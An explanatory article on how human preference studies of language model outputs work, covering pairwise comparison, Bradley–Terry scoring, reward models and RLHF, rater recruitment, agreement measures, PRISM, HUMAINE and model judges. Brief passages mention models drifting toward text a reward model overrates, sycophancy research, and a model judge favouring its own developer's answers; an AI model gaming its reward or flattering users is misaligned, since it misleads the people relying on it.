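# How human raters are used to find out what shapes preferences over language model outputs

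## What a human preference study measures and why developers run one

In a human preference study, paid or volunteer raters read answers written by language models and say which they prefer. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In the basic task, called pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better, or that they tie. Developers use the results to compare models and to train new ones. Researchers also use them to look for factors, which are properties of an answer associated with its being chosen or rejected, such as length, accuracy or agreement with the user.

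*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a short example. The prompt is a Reddit post by a 20-year-old man who has his first ever date the next day. He and the girl will cycle half an hour to the beach, he is "really nervous and excited", and he wants tips. He summarized the post in 21 words, mentioning three years in a relationship, calling himself terrified, and asking what to bring and do. A model's 28-word summary includes the day and the bicycles, describes him as a bit nervous and excited, and ends with thanks.

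A rater who picks the model's version may have preferred the extra detail, the milder and more accurate account of his mood, the full sentences, the thanks, or simply a longer summary. The dataset records only the choice. To separate these possible reasons, researchers need many comparisons in which the properties vary in different combinations, and a regression that estimates a weight for each property. If the longer answers in a dataset are nearly always more detailed too, length is a confounder for detail, because choices that seem to reward detail may really be caused by length.

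### Why people judge open-ended answers

A summary has no single correct version to check it against, but automatic metrics can score it. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. Earlier critics had found that ROUGE scores matched human judgement poorly. When Stiennon and colleagues tuned summaries to score well on ROUGE, raters liked them less than summaries tuned to score well with a model that predicted raters' choices.

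Most of what people ask of a chatbot is more like writing a summary than answering an exam question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 57% of the prompts OpenAI's customers had sent by early 2022 were open-ended generation or brainstorming. About 18% were classification or question answering, which are better suited to automatic scoring. More generally, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) argues that human feedback helps most where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down as rules.

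Raters could score each answer out of ten instead of comparing two answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparisons because they could not get a large crowd to follow one scoring scheme. On their public website, a visitor writes any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

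The "both are bad" button lets researchers collect an absolute judgement alongside a relative one. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. They assume that a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below a threshold of acceptable quality, and otherwise picks the better one. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against a mean of 17.1%. In 2024, which accounts for most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. So the raters had raised their threshold or begun to look harder for flaws, while their ordering of the models stayed the same. Pairwise comparison avoids this drift, but a win does not show that the winning answer was good.

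### Three uses of the same judgements

The best-known use of these studies is to rank models. Chatbot Arena turns votes into a public leaderboard. It had gathered about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), more than 3 million by the following year. To rank models, it is enough to know which one won each comparison.

Developers also use the judgements for training. They fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a rater would prefer, and then train a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This places greater demands on the data than ranking does, because the reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen.

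The third use is to learn what people value. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) uses the PRISM dataset. Participants in PRISM first rated, from 0 to 100, how important eight attributes of an AI's answers were, such as being factual. They then wrote prompts and, for each opening prompt, scored answers from up to four models. Because the same people did both tasks, researchers can compare the priorities participants stated with what they rewarded in their scores.

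One dataset can serve several of these purposes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 label how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, then estimated which features predicted the raters' choices. But a dataset gathered for one purpose can lack what another needs. The public log that Chen and colleagues used gives the language, the number of turns and the length of each answer, but not the text, so researchers can use it to produce a ranking but can learn little from it about why an answer won.

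### The Bradley–Terry model

The simplest summary of a model's results is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. Win rates are misleading when models face different opponents, as they do on Arena. Chiang and colleagues pair models of similar strength because the outcomes of those comparisons are uncertain. A strong model compared mostly with other strong models may therefore win only half the time.

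The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, handles this by giving every model a strength score s and tying the chance of a win to the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

If the scores are equal, A's chance of winning is one half. If A's score is 0.4 higher than B's, exp(−0.4) is about 0.67 and 1 / 1.67 is about 0.60, so A should win about 60% of the comparisons. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, so Chiang and colleagues fix one model's score at zero. A computer then finds the other scores that make the observed votes most probable. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, express the same relation on a wider scale, where a difference of 0.4 becomes about 70 points.

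Using the formula means assuming that quality can be measured on a single scale. If A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 0.4, A must lead C by 0.8 and win about 69% of the time. But raters might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone, and C to A for its brevity, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Chiang and colleagues compute error margins that stay valid for the best-fitting scores even when the formula is only an approximation, but this does not make the single-scale assumption true. The basic formula also cannot represent ties. Bai and colleagues left out ties and every comparison in which the rater had expressed only the weakest available preference, and counted all the others equally.

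### Reward models and RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same formula to single answers instead of whole models. Developers usually start with a model already trained to imitate good answers written by people. The procedure then has three steps.

1. Raters compare answers. Ouyang and colleagues had each rater rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking.
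2. Developers train the reward model on the pairs. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, and training adjusts it so that the chosen answer gets the higher number.
3. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

In the second step, the error on one pair is −log(1 / (1 + exp(−d))), where d is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. The expression inside the logarithm is the chosen answer's probability of winning under the Bradley–Terry model. The error is about 0.51 if the chosen answer's reward is 0.4 higher than the other's, and about 0.91 if it is 0.4 lower. Training lowers the average error over all the pairs, so the difference in reward comes to indicate the odds that a rater will prefer one answer to the other. Bai and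 colleagues checked those odds against choices held back from training. A reward model trained only on helpfulness judgements predicted them very well, and one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgements was slightly underconfident.

That accuracy holds for answers like those the raters saw. In the third step, the language model can drift towards unfamiliar text that the reward model happens to score highly. Bai and colleagues report significant failures of this kind when training pushed scores much higher. To limit this drift, Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the language model's answers become less probable under the model that training started from.

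### How the method developed

Researchers first used human feedback in this way in 2017, to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. In a 2019 attempt at summarisation, raters approved of summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by managing their raters closely. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement until raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons. The 64,832 comparisons they released therefore reflect a notion of quality that the researchers had taught the raters.

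The results supported training on human feedback. Raters preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. With length held equal, raters preferred their summaries about 5 points less often, but still chose those from a larger version, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time.

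In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the procedure from summaries to general instructions, using about 40 contractors as raters, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons.

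In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, raters asked for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer, which was then treated as the worse answer in training. The researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and agreed with them only about 63% of the time. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of judgement did much worse than chance on the other, so a single question about which answer was "better" would have mixed two conflicting standards in unknown proportions. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic then kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used an AI model to judge harmlessness.

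### What the method assumes

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ratings often record no stable preference. They set out three assumptions about the data used in RLHF. The first is that each rater has a preference about the answers on the screen. A rater who does not care which summary of the beach post is better can still click on one, and that click looks the same as one that reflects a preference.

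The task must also capture the raters' preferences. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, so the two can disagree even when they want the same thing. The setting matters too, because an Arena voter judges answers to their own question, whereas Ouyang and colleagues' contractors had to infer what strangers wanted from the prompts they wrote.

The remaining assumption is that pooling many raters' choices gives developers a target worth aiming at. A Bradley–Terry score doesn't distinguish a population in which everyone leans slightly towards A from one in which 60% firmly want A and 40% firmly want B. These populations can both produce a 60% win rate for A, and so the same fitted difference of 0.4. Ouyang and colleagues, whose raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, wrote that no one can train a system to fit everybody's preferences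 at once. They did find that pooling carried over within their own workforce, with reward models predicting 69.6% of the choices of raters left out of training and 72.4% of the choices of raters included in it. Both groups came from the same contractor team, so the result doesn't show whether pooling carries over to the public.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that all three assumptions plausibly hold when one answer is clearly better, but they question them for value-laden and ambiguous judgements.

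### Being preferred and being aligned

Even when a preference is stable, well measured and widely shared, the preferred answer can fail to meet the developers' alignment goal, which is the behaviour they have decided to train a model towards and judge it by. For Ouyang and colleagues, the goal was for the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant admits that it does not know and suggests a web search. The other answer is a fluent explanation that cites a government website and states that there are 270 electors, of whom a candidate needs 250. There are actually 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win. The reward models scored the second answer much higher. Part of this failure may have occurred because researchers wrote both answers by hand, while the reward models were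 trained only on text written by models.

Raters make related mistakes themselves. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying is not helpful, but the raters still often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Sharma and colleagues showed raters persuasive defences of 266 common misconceptions alongside corrections, and did not let the raters look anything up. The raters usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

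Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they were collecting training data. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers "really care about".

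## Choosing the raters: crowdworkers, experts, users and representative samples

Most studies use paid crowdworkers, hire domain experts, collect votes from users of a public site, or recruit a sample matched to a census. OpenAI's contractors applied a standard that researchers had written, while visitors to Chatbot Arena judge by whatever matters to them. The choice of raters affects which flaws they are likely to notice and whose preferences the results describe.

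### What each pool can judge

Crowdworkers do short paid tasks online, through platforms such as Prolific or data companies such as Scale AI. There are enough of them to judge tens of thousands of pairs of answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1,000 Scale AI workers scored the answers in HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA training dataset. Crowdworkers can say which answer they find clearer or more useful, but they are less likely to notice a wrong drug dose or a misread statute.

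Domain experts can catch those errors, but only within a narrow range. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) took the questions on which experts' scores differed most from a model's and asked the experts to keep their own answer, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective. The experts also saw the model's reasoning where it was available. They deferred to the model more often on questions near their field than on questions within their specialism, though the test covered only ten questions of each kind. Experts can also disagree with one another, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers should study such disagreement in subjective evaluation, not simply remove it.

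A study can use both experts and crowdworkers. In MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, two raters with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 response pairs, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

Users of a comparison site judge answers to their own questions, but the site does not select who takes part. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) criticises Arena for relying on anonymous, self-selected visitors. All three authors work for Prolific, which supplies paid participants to researchers and so competes with this way of collecting votes.

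To build a census-matched sample, researchers set quotas so that groups defined by characteristics such as age and ethnicity make up the same share of the sample as of a country's population. The sample is matched only on the characteristics in the quotas. Sixty-year-olds who do paid tasks on Prolific, for example, are probably more at ease with computers than most people their age, and an age quota doesn't correct for this.

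### Screening, training and attention checks

The easiest way to find qualified raters is to ask people about their qualifications, but those who claim expertise may do no better than those who don't. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), raters judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Native-speaking crowdworkers who had declared expertise in English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who hadn't. Local students with English as a second language were right 80.8% of the time. The researchers suspect that Prolific's description of the expertise didn't make clear that they meant linguistics. They could detect the problem because their task had correct answers. Preference studies have no such answers, so unsuitable raters are harder to detect.

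Researchers can insert attention checks, which are questions that any careful reader should get right. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 15 people label quotations from community discussions about health and vaccination, then used a few labels on which 13 or 14 of them agreed as checks in the main study. Raters in that study failed 11.6% of the checks. This method works only with items on which nearly everyone agrees, because on more divisive items researchers would penalize raters for honestly holding a minority opinion.

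Petrova and colleagues monitored raters while they chatted with models. A small language model flagged single-word messages, repeated pasting and signs of disengagement, and gave the rater advice. Raters had to leave the study after three warnings, which affected less than 1.6% of the sample. The monitoring covered only the messages, so someone who chatted properly and then clicked any button to give a rating would have passed. Platforms such as Prolific usually pay a fixed sum per task, which can encourage this kind of haste because raters who finish faster earn more per hour. Petrova and colleagues paid Prolific's recommended rate of £9 an hour for a task that typically took 15 minutes.

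Training raters can make their judgements more uniform. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, trained theirs to apply the researchers' idea of a good summary. But raters who have learned one standard will agree with one another even if nobody outside the study shares it. Training is therefore useful when a study needs a particular standard applied consistently, but harmful when the study aims to learn what people want.

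### Measuring inter-rater agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same judgement on the same item. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who click at random between two answers will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement. The expected agreement, p_e, is how often the two raters would agree if each kept their overall share of A and B choices but assigned them to items at random.

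Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs. They both choose A on 50 pairs and both choose B on 20, so p_o is 0.70. The first rater chose A 60 times in total and the second chose it 70 times. By chance, they would both choose A on 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of the pairs and both choose B on 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so p_e is 0.54. Kappa is then 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35, which means their agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

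The agreement percentages from earlier studies look more modest when converted to kappa. If raters choose each answer equally often and cannot declare ties, the 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors corresponds to a kappa of 0.46, and the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their raters to 0.26.

When raters also indicate how much better an answer is, researchers often measure agreement with a weighted kappa. With quadratic weights, the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of the distance between judgements. On a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle, a disagreement between the extremes counts 16 times as much as one between neighbouring steps. Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, works with any number of raters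 and is also 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Low agreement between raters can have several causes, which call for different responses. If raters were careless, researchers can remove their judgements. If the instructions or prompts were unclear, researchers can rewrite them. But if the raters wanted different things, there is nothing to fix, and taking a majority vote hides a real division. The pattern of disagreement can help identify the cause. A few people who disagree with everyone may be careless, while a prompt that divides otherwise reliable raters may be ambiguous. A split that follows age or politics suggests a difference in values or needs. Some disagreement also comes from raters who would judge the same pair differently if they saw it again.

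### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2025) used individual judgements from the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets to look for the causes of disagreement between raters. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the examples with high disagreement, as if they were errors.

A pair of answers counted as "diverging" if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who thought it significantly better.

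The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement had a kappa of just under 0.6. A pair could have several causes, so the shares for each cause add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What raters split over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | Two valid readings of the request | 20% | 22% |
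| Length | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a request calls for caution | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Answer or refusal | Whether to comply at all | 5% | 4% |
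| Two refusals | How to decline or correct the user | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes that raters missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause in both datasets. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words of factors to consider, and another wrote 53 words saying that it depends on the person. A rater could reasonably prefer either. An unclear prompt can have the same effect. When a user told models to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one described itself as robust and scalable, while the other printed only a command prompt.

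Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and not mistakes. The evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that most split pairs gave raters something reasonable to disagree about. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading each pair, so if a rater had clicked carelessly on the necklace question, the split would still have looked like a disagreement over length.

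The distinction affects training. Zhang and colleagues fitted reward models to each dataset and found that the models gave the two answers in a divisive pair scores about as far apart as those in a pair on which raters agreed, even when trained on every individual judgement rather than just the majority's. A chatbot trained on such a reward model would learn to satisfy one side of the disagreement.

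### How PRISM recruited its participants

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to record disagreement along with information about the people who disagreed. They recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific in late 2023. For the UK and the US, they used samples of at least 300 people each, matched to simplified census data on age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific's workers elsewhere are concentrated in Europe and North America, so the researchers opened 33 separate country studies and set quotas that gave each part of the world similar numbers of participants.

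The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. Participants rated the importance of different attributes, described their backgrounds, values and use of chatbots, and wrote instructions for how an AI should behave. They then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about a subject that people in their community, culture or country disagree about.

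The answers came from 21 models, which Kirk and colleagues told to stay within 50 words so that length would not influence the scores. Participants scored each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. They then continued the conversation with the model they had scored highest, scoring two of its answers at each turn. Finally, they rated possible reasons for their choice and commented on the conversation. They had no guidelines on what made an answer good. The study collected 8,011 conversations with 68,371 scored answers.

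The ranking of models depended on who took part. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, while Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa. Chance may explain some of this, since the researchers also found that samples of 100 people were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly.

Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of biased samples by simulating 100 people choosing one model for everyone. When all 100 were American men, the choice tended to suit the full US sample less well than when the 100 were drawn from that full sample. When all 100 were white, the choice seemed to suit the full sample slightly better but non-white participants worse. A choice can therefore suit a population well on average while suiting a minority poorly, and whether that is acceptable depends on whose preferences should count.

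Kirk and colleagues also applied their ranking method to Chatbot Arena's votes. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena, and some small open models did much better. But PRISM's prompts were more about values and controversy and less about coding, and its participants had different reasons for taking part, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from who the raters were. PRISM's sample still leans towards white, Western and educated participants.

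### HUMAINE: how preferences vary across a population

Petrova and colleagues built HUMAINE to measure such group differences on a larger scale. They began with a pilot of 514 people, representative of the US population. Each person did six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or following up a job application, using a different model each time, and rated the experience on 30 aspects. The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds ratings that rise and fall together. It indicated four groups:

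- core task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness
- trust, ethics and safety

The researchers originally planned a five-part scheme, but the estimated correlation between "task effectiveness" and "reasoning and understanding" was 1.006. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so participants evidently did not treat these as separate qualities.

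In the main study, 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models on those four dimensions and chose an overall winner. Participants picked their own topics, sent each message to two anonymous models at once, and had to exchange at least three turns before judging. Recruitment covered 22 strata, ten in the US and twelve in the UK, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. The 119,890 judgements across five questions amount to about 24,000 comparisons, or roughly one per participant. The data can therefore show differences between groups but very little about how consistent any one person is.

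The analysis extends the Bradley–Terry model in two ways. First, each model has a general strength θ and a set of adjustments for the rater's age, ethnic and political groups. If u is the sum of a model's three adjustments, then A's advantage over B for a given rater is:

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

Secondly, the formula allows for ties:

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

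The parameter ν measures how readily raters declare a tie on a given question. For two equally strong models, η is 0 and the chance of a tie is ν / (2 + ν), so a tie rate of 10% implies a ν of about 0.22 and a rate of 65% implies about 3.7.

The model is hierarchical, so it also estimates how much groups differ in general. If a group has little data, its adjustments stay close to zero unless the evidence for a difference is strong. For the overall scores, Petrova and colleagues weighted the group adjustments by each group's share of the US and UK populations.

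Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among 28 models, most of them from 2025 or shortly before, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Age divided raters most, with a model's rank within an age group differing from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

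These averages probably overstate the differences in taste, because many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to tell apart, and a tiny change could move them several places. The analysis also adds the adjustments for different groups together, although some groups' effects did not combine that way. Interactions between age and politics accounted for 35% of the variation in tie rates across combinations of the two in the UK, compared with 7% in the US, but some of the UK combinations included very few people.

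Participants declared a tie in 65% of judgements on trust, ethics and safety, against 10% for the overall winner. The models may have been similar on trust, ethics and safety, but the conversations also gave participants little evidence to judge by. About 72% were requests for information, with health, sport, technology and cooking among the most common subjects, and a chat about a recipe, for example, rarely tests a model's ethics. Ties for overall winner also rose with age, from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest.

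The finding that representative samples matter serves Prolific's commercial interests. Petrova and colleagues have released the dataset, so others can check the group differences. Their broader criticism of Arena would be harder to check, because HUMAINE differs from Arena in its tasks and questions as well as its raters. The study also did not cover other countries or set quotas for gender, education or income.

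### Can a model judge stand in for people?

A model judge is a language model that picks the better of two answers or scores answers one at a time. It costs far less than a panel of raters and can match a panel's average quite well. For *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), three experts from each of four communities judged which of two replies better fitted their community. Across 200 examples, model judges agreed with the expert majority about 78% of the time.

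*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measures whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions. In the study, 468 Prolific workers scored 900 answers. Scores from OpenAI's o3 matched the workers' average more closely (alpha of 0.583) than an individual worker's scores matched the average of the others (0.320), so o3 was more useful than one more crowdworker for predicting the crowd's average. The researchers tended to side with o3 in the cases they examined where it disagreed with the workers, and they suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. This is a good reason to use o3 to apply the researchers' standard, but it isn't evidence about what the workers preferred.

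Average agreement can also hide consistent differences. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared three model judges with human raters on 27,734 pairs of answers from PRISM, Arena and a third dataset, leaving out prompts with one correct answer. Models and people agreed about 70% of the time. The researchers used a program to find recurring differences between answers, then estimated how each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held equal.

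Fulfilling a harmful or inappropriate request improved an answer's chances of being chosen by about six percentage points less when GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge than when people were. Both models and the third judge, Gemini 3 Flash, favoured answers built around concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards flexibility and uncertainty. GPT-5.1 also chose answers from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Some of that gap is probably due to the content of those answers, because about a quarter of the relevant cases involved the difference over harmful requests.

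On academic and legal advice from Reddit, agreement between GPT-5.1 and users fell to about 30%, well below the 50% expected by chance. In the legal forum, users rated automated comments pointing to outside resources highly, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. Users also favoured advice such as filing a lawsuit or calling the police more than GPT-5.1 did. Reddit users are not raters comparing two answers for a study, and they may reward a comment for reasons that do not appear in its text. Even so, the 70% agreement found in general chat clearly cannot be assumed for specialised advice.

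Model judges also usually pick a winner when human raters disagree. In MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found that a model judge did so in 73.8% of the pairs on which raters disagreed, about as often as when they agreed (73.1%). When raters were split between an answer that complied and one that refused, the judge chose the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. This is compatible with the finding of Wedgwood and colleagues, because a judge can choose compliance in most cases and still do so less often than people would.

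Predicting an individual rater's judgements is harder than predicting a crowd's. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained raters, who could prefer either answer or choose "neutral". Four models from 2024 and 2025 reproduced an individual's judgements 45% of the time for harmlessness and 50% for helpfulness, against 33% by chance. The best recommended set-up, which gave the model eight of the rater's earlier judgements and the rater's reasons for them, reached 58% and 56%. Across all set-ups, however, the method did not significantly beat always predicting the rater's most common choice. Raters who departed from the consensus were harder to predict on both tasks, and those who often chose "neutral" were much harder to predict on helpfulness. A study that replaces people with models is therefore likely to represent undecided and dissenting raters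 least accurately.

### When models help human raters

Researchers sometimes keep human raters but show them a model's suggestions to review. Schroeder and colleagues tested this with 350 raters and 7,000 annotations. Raters read quotations from community discussions in New York and Boston and marked the themes that applied. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. These labels appeared as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen. Five raters labelled each quotation under each condition, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

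GPT-4's suggestions did not save raters time. For the New York material, raters spent 54 seconds on each quotation without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them. Part of the increase may come from an extra question asking whether the suggestions were useful. Raters who saw suggestions generally felt more confident, and they adopted the suggested labels so often that the overall distribution of labels changed.

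Scoring models against labels that people chose with the models' help is circular. When Schroeder and colleagues did this, the models' measured performance rose significantly. The task was to identify themes rather than compare answers, but a rater who sees a model's verdict before choosing between answers could be swayed in the same way. Attention checks would be unlikely to expose the problem, because raters in the New York experiments who saw suggestions failed the understanding checks at about the same rate as those who worked alone.

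## Designing the comparison: which answers are shown and what raters are asked

The answers researchers show raters, and the questions they ask about them, limit what a study can find. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular reply about how healing takes time. If the model writes only secular replies, raters can pick the kindest or the clearest, but researchers cannot learn from those choices that some raters wanted a religious one.

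### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, call a preference measurable if the answers in a dataset differ in the relevant property, so that choices could reveal it. They call a preference expressed if the property predicts which answers the raters chose. For example, when the choices show no pattern related to emojis, researchers can conclude that emojis matter little to these raters only if many pairs differed in their use of emojis.

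The Bradley–Terry formula shows why more data of the same kind does not help. Suppose that xA and xB measure how much religious comfort two replies offer, that w is the weight raters give to it, and that the replies are otherwise equally good:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w(xA − xB)))

If xA equals xB, the result is one half for any value of w. Such comparisons therefore cannot distinguish a strong preference from a strong aversion or from indifference, however many are collected.

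Properties that rarely differ between answers cause a milder version of the problem. If religious content differs in only 1% of 10,000 comparisons, researchers can use only 100 choices to estimate its win rate, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If it differed in all 10,000, the margin would be about 1 point.

Researchers sometimes remove a difference between answers on purpose. PRISM's 50-word limit made the dataset poorly suited to studying preferences about length, but made length less likely to confound other factors.

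### PRISM and Community Alignment

Movva and colleagues compared PRISM with Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons that Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Both projects asked raters to start conversations about values, but they produced the answers differently. PRISM drew on 21 models at a high temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. For Community Alignment, one model was instructed to write four answers at once that represented diverse values.

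The answers in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model refuses. When a rater asks about abortion, for example, one model gives substantive information and another declines to discuss it. The answers in Community Alignment are fairly consistent in style but vary in content. For example, one recommends practical steps and another a change of mindset, or one is optimistic and another critical. PRISM is therefore more useful for studying how people want a chatbot to handle a controversial question than for studying which values they want in the reply.

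Movva and colleagues think the sampling methods probably explain the contrast. But the datasets also differ in their raters, languages and models, and PRISM had a word limit, so the comparison alone can't prove this. Zhang, Milli and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and showed each participant 20 of them, with four answers to choose from for each prompt. Usually, two answers represented opposite values, one was balanced, and the fourth was the standard answer of Llama 3.3, an open model.

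The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual autonomy. Participants' scores centred on the balanced answers but spread widely in every direction. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to classify their answers. In English, all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of the participants' scores.

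Some of the spread among people is probably noise. Only 70% of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so a participant's position on each was based on about seven choices, while a model's score was an average over all the relevant prompts and 20 repetitions. Noise would not explain why people centred on balanced answers while every model leaned in the same direction.

For a preference study, it is more useful to know how often at least one of the four answers in a set expresses a given value. With ordinary sampling, an average of 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival answer. When the researchers told a model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%. Changing the temperature had no such consistent effect. A higher temperature makes the wording less predictable, but the model can still express the same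 values in different words.

The difference also appeared in training. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried four methods of steering a model towards each of the four values. All four methods worked poorly with PRISM's original answers and much better with answers written to be diverse, even though one model wrote the diverse answers and 21 wrote PRISM's.

Asking a model for diverse answers can introduce its own distortions, because the model determines how they differ. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, with length held equal. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. The model had probably added it to make one answer different from the others. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist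 or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

Researchers can look for such problems before they pay for any ratings, because the preferences a dataset can measure depend only on the answers it contains. Movva and colleagues identify these preferences with a program that finds differences that recur across pairs of answers, without using the raters' choices.

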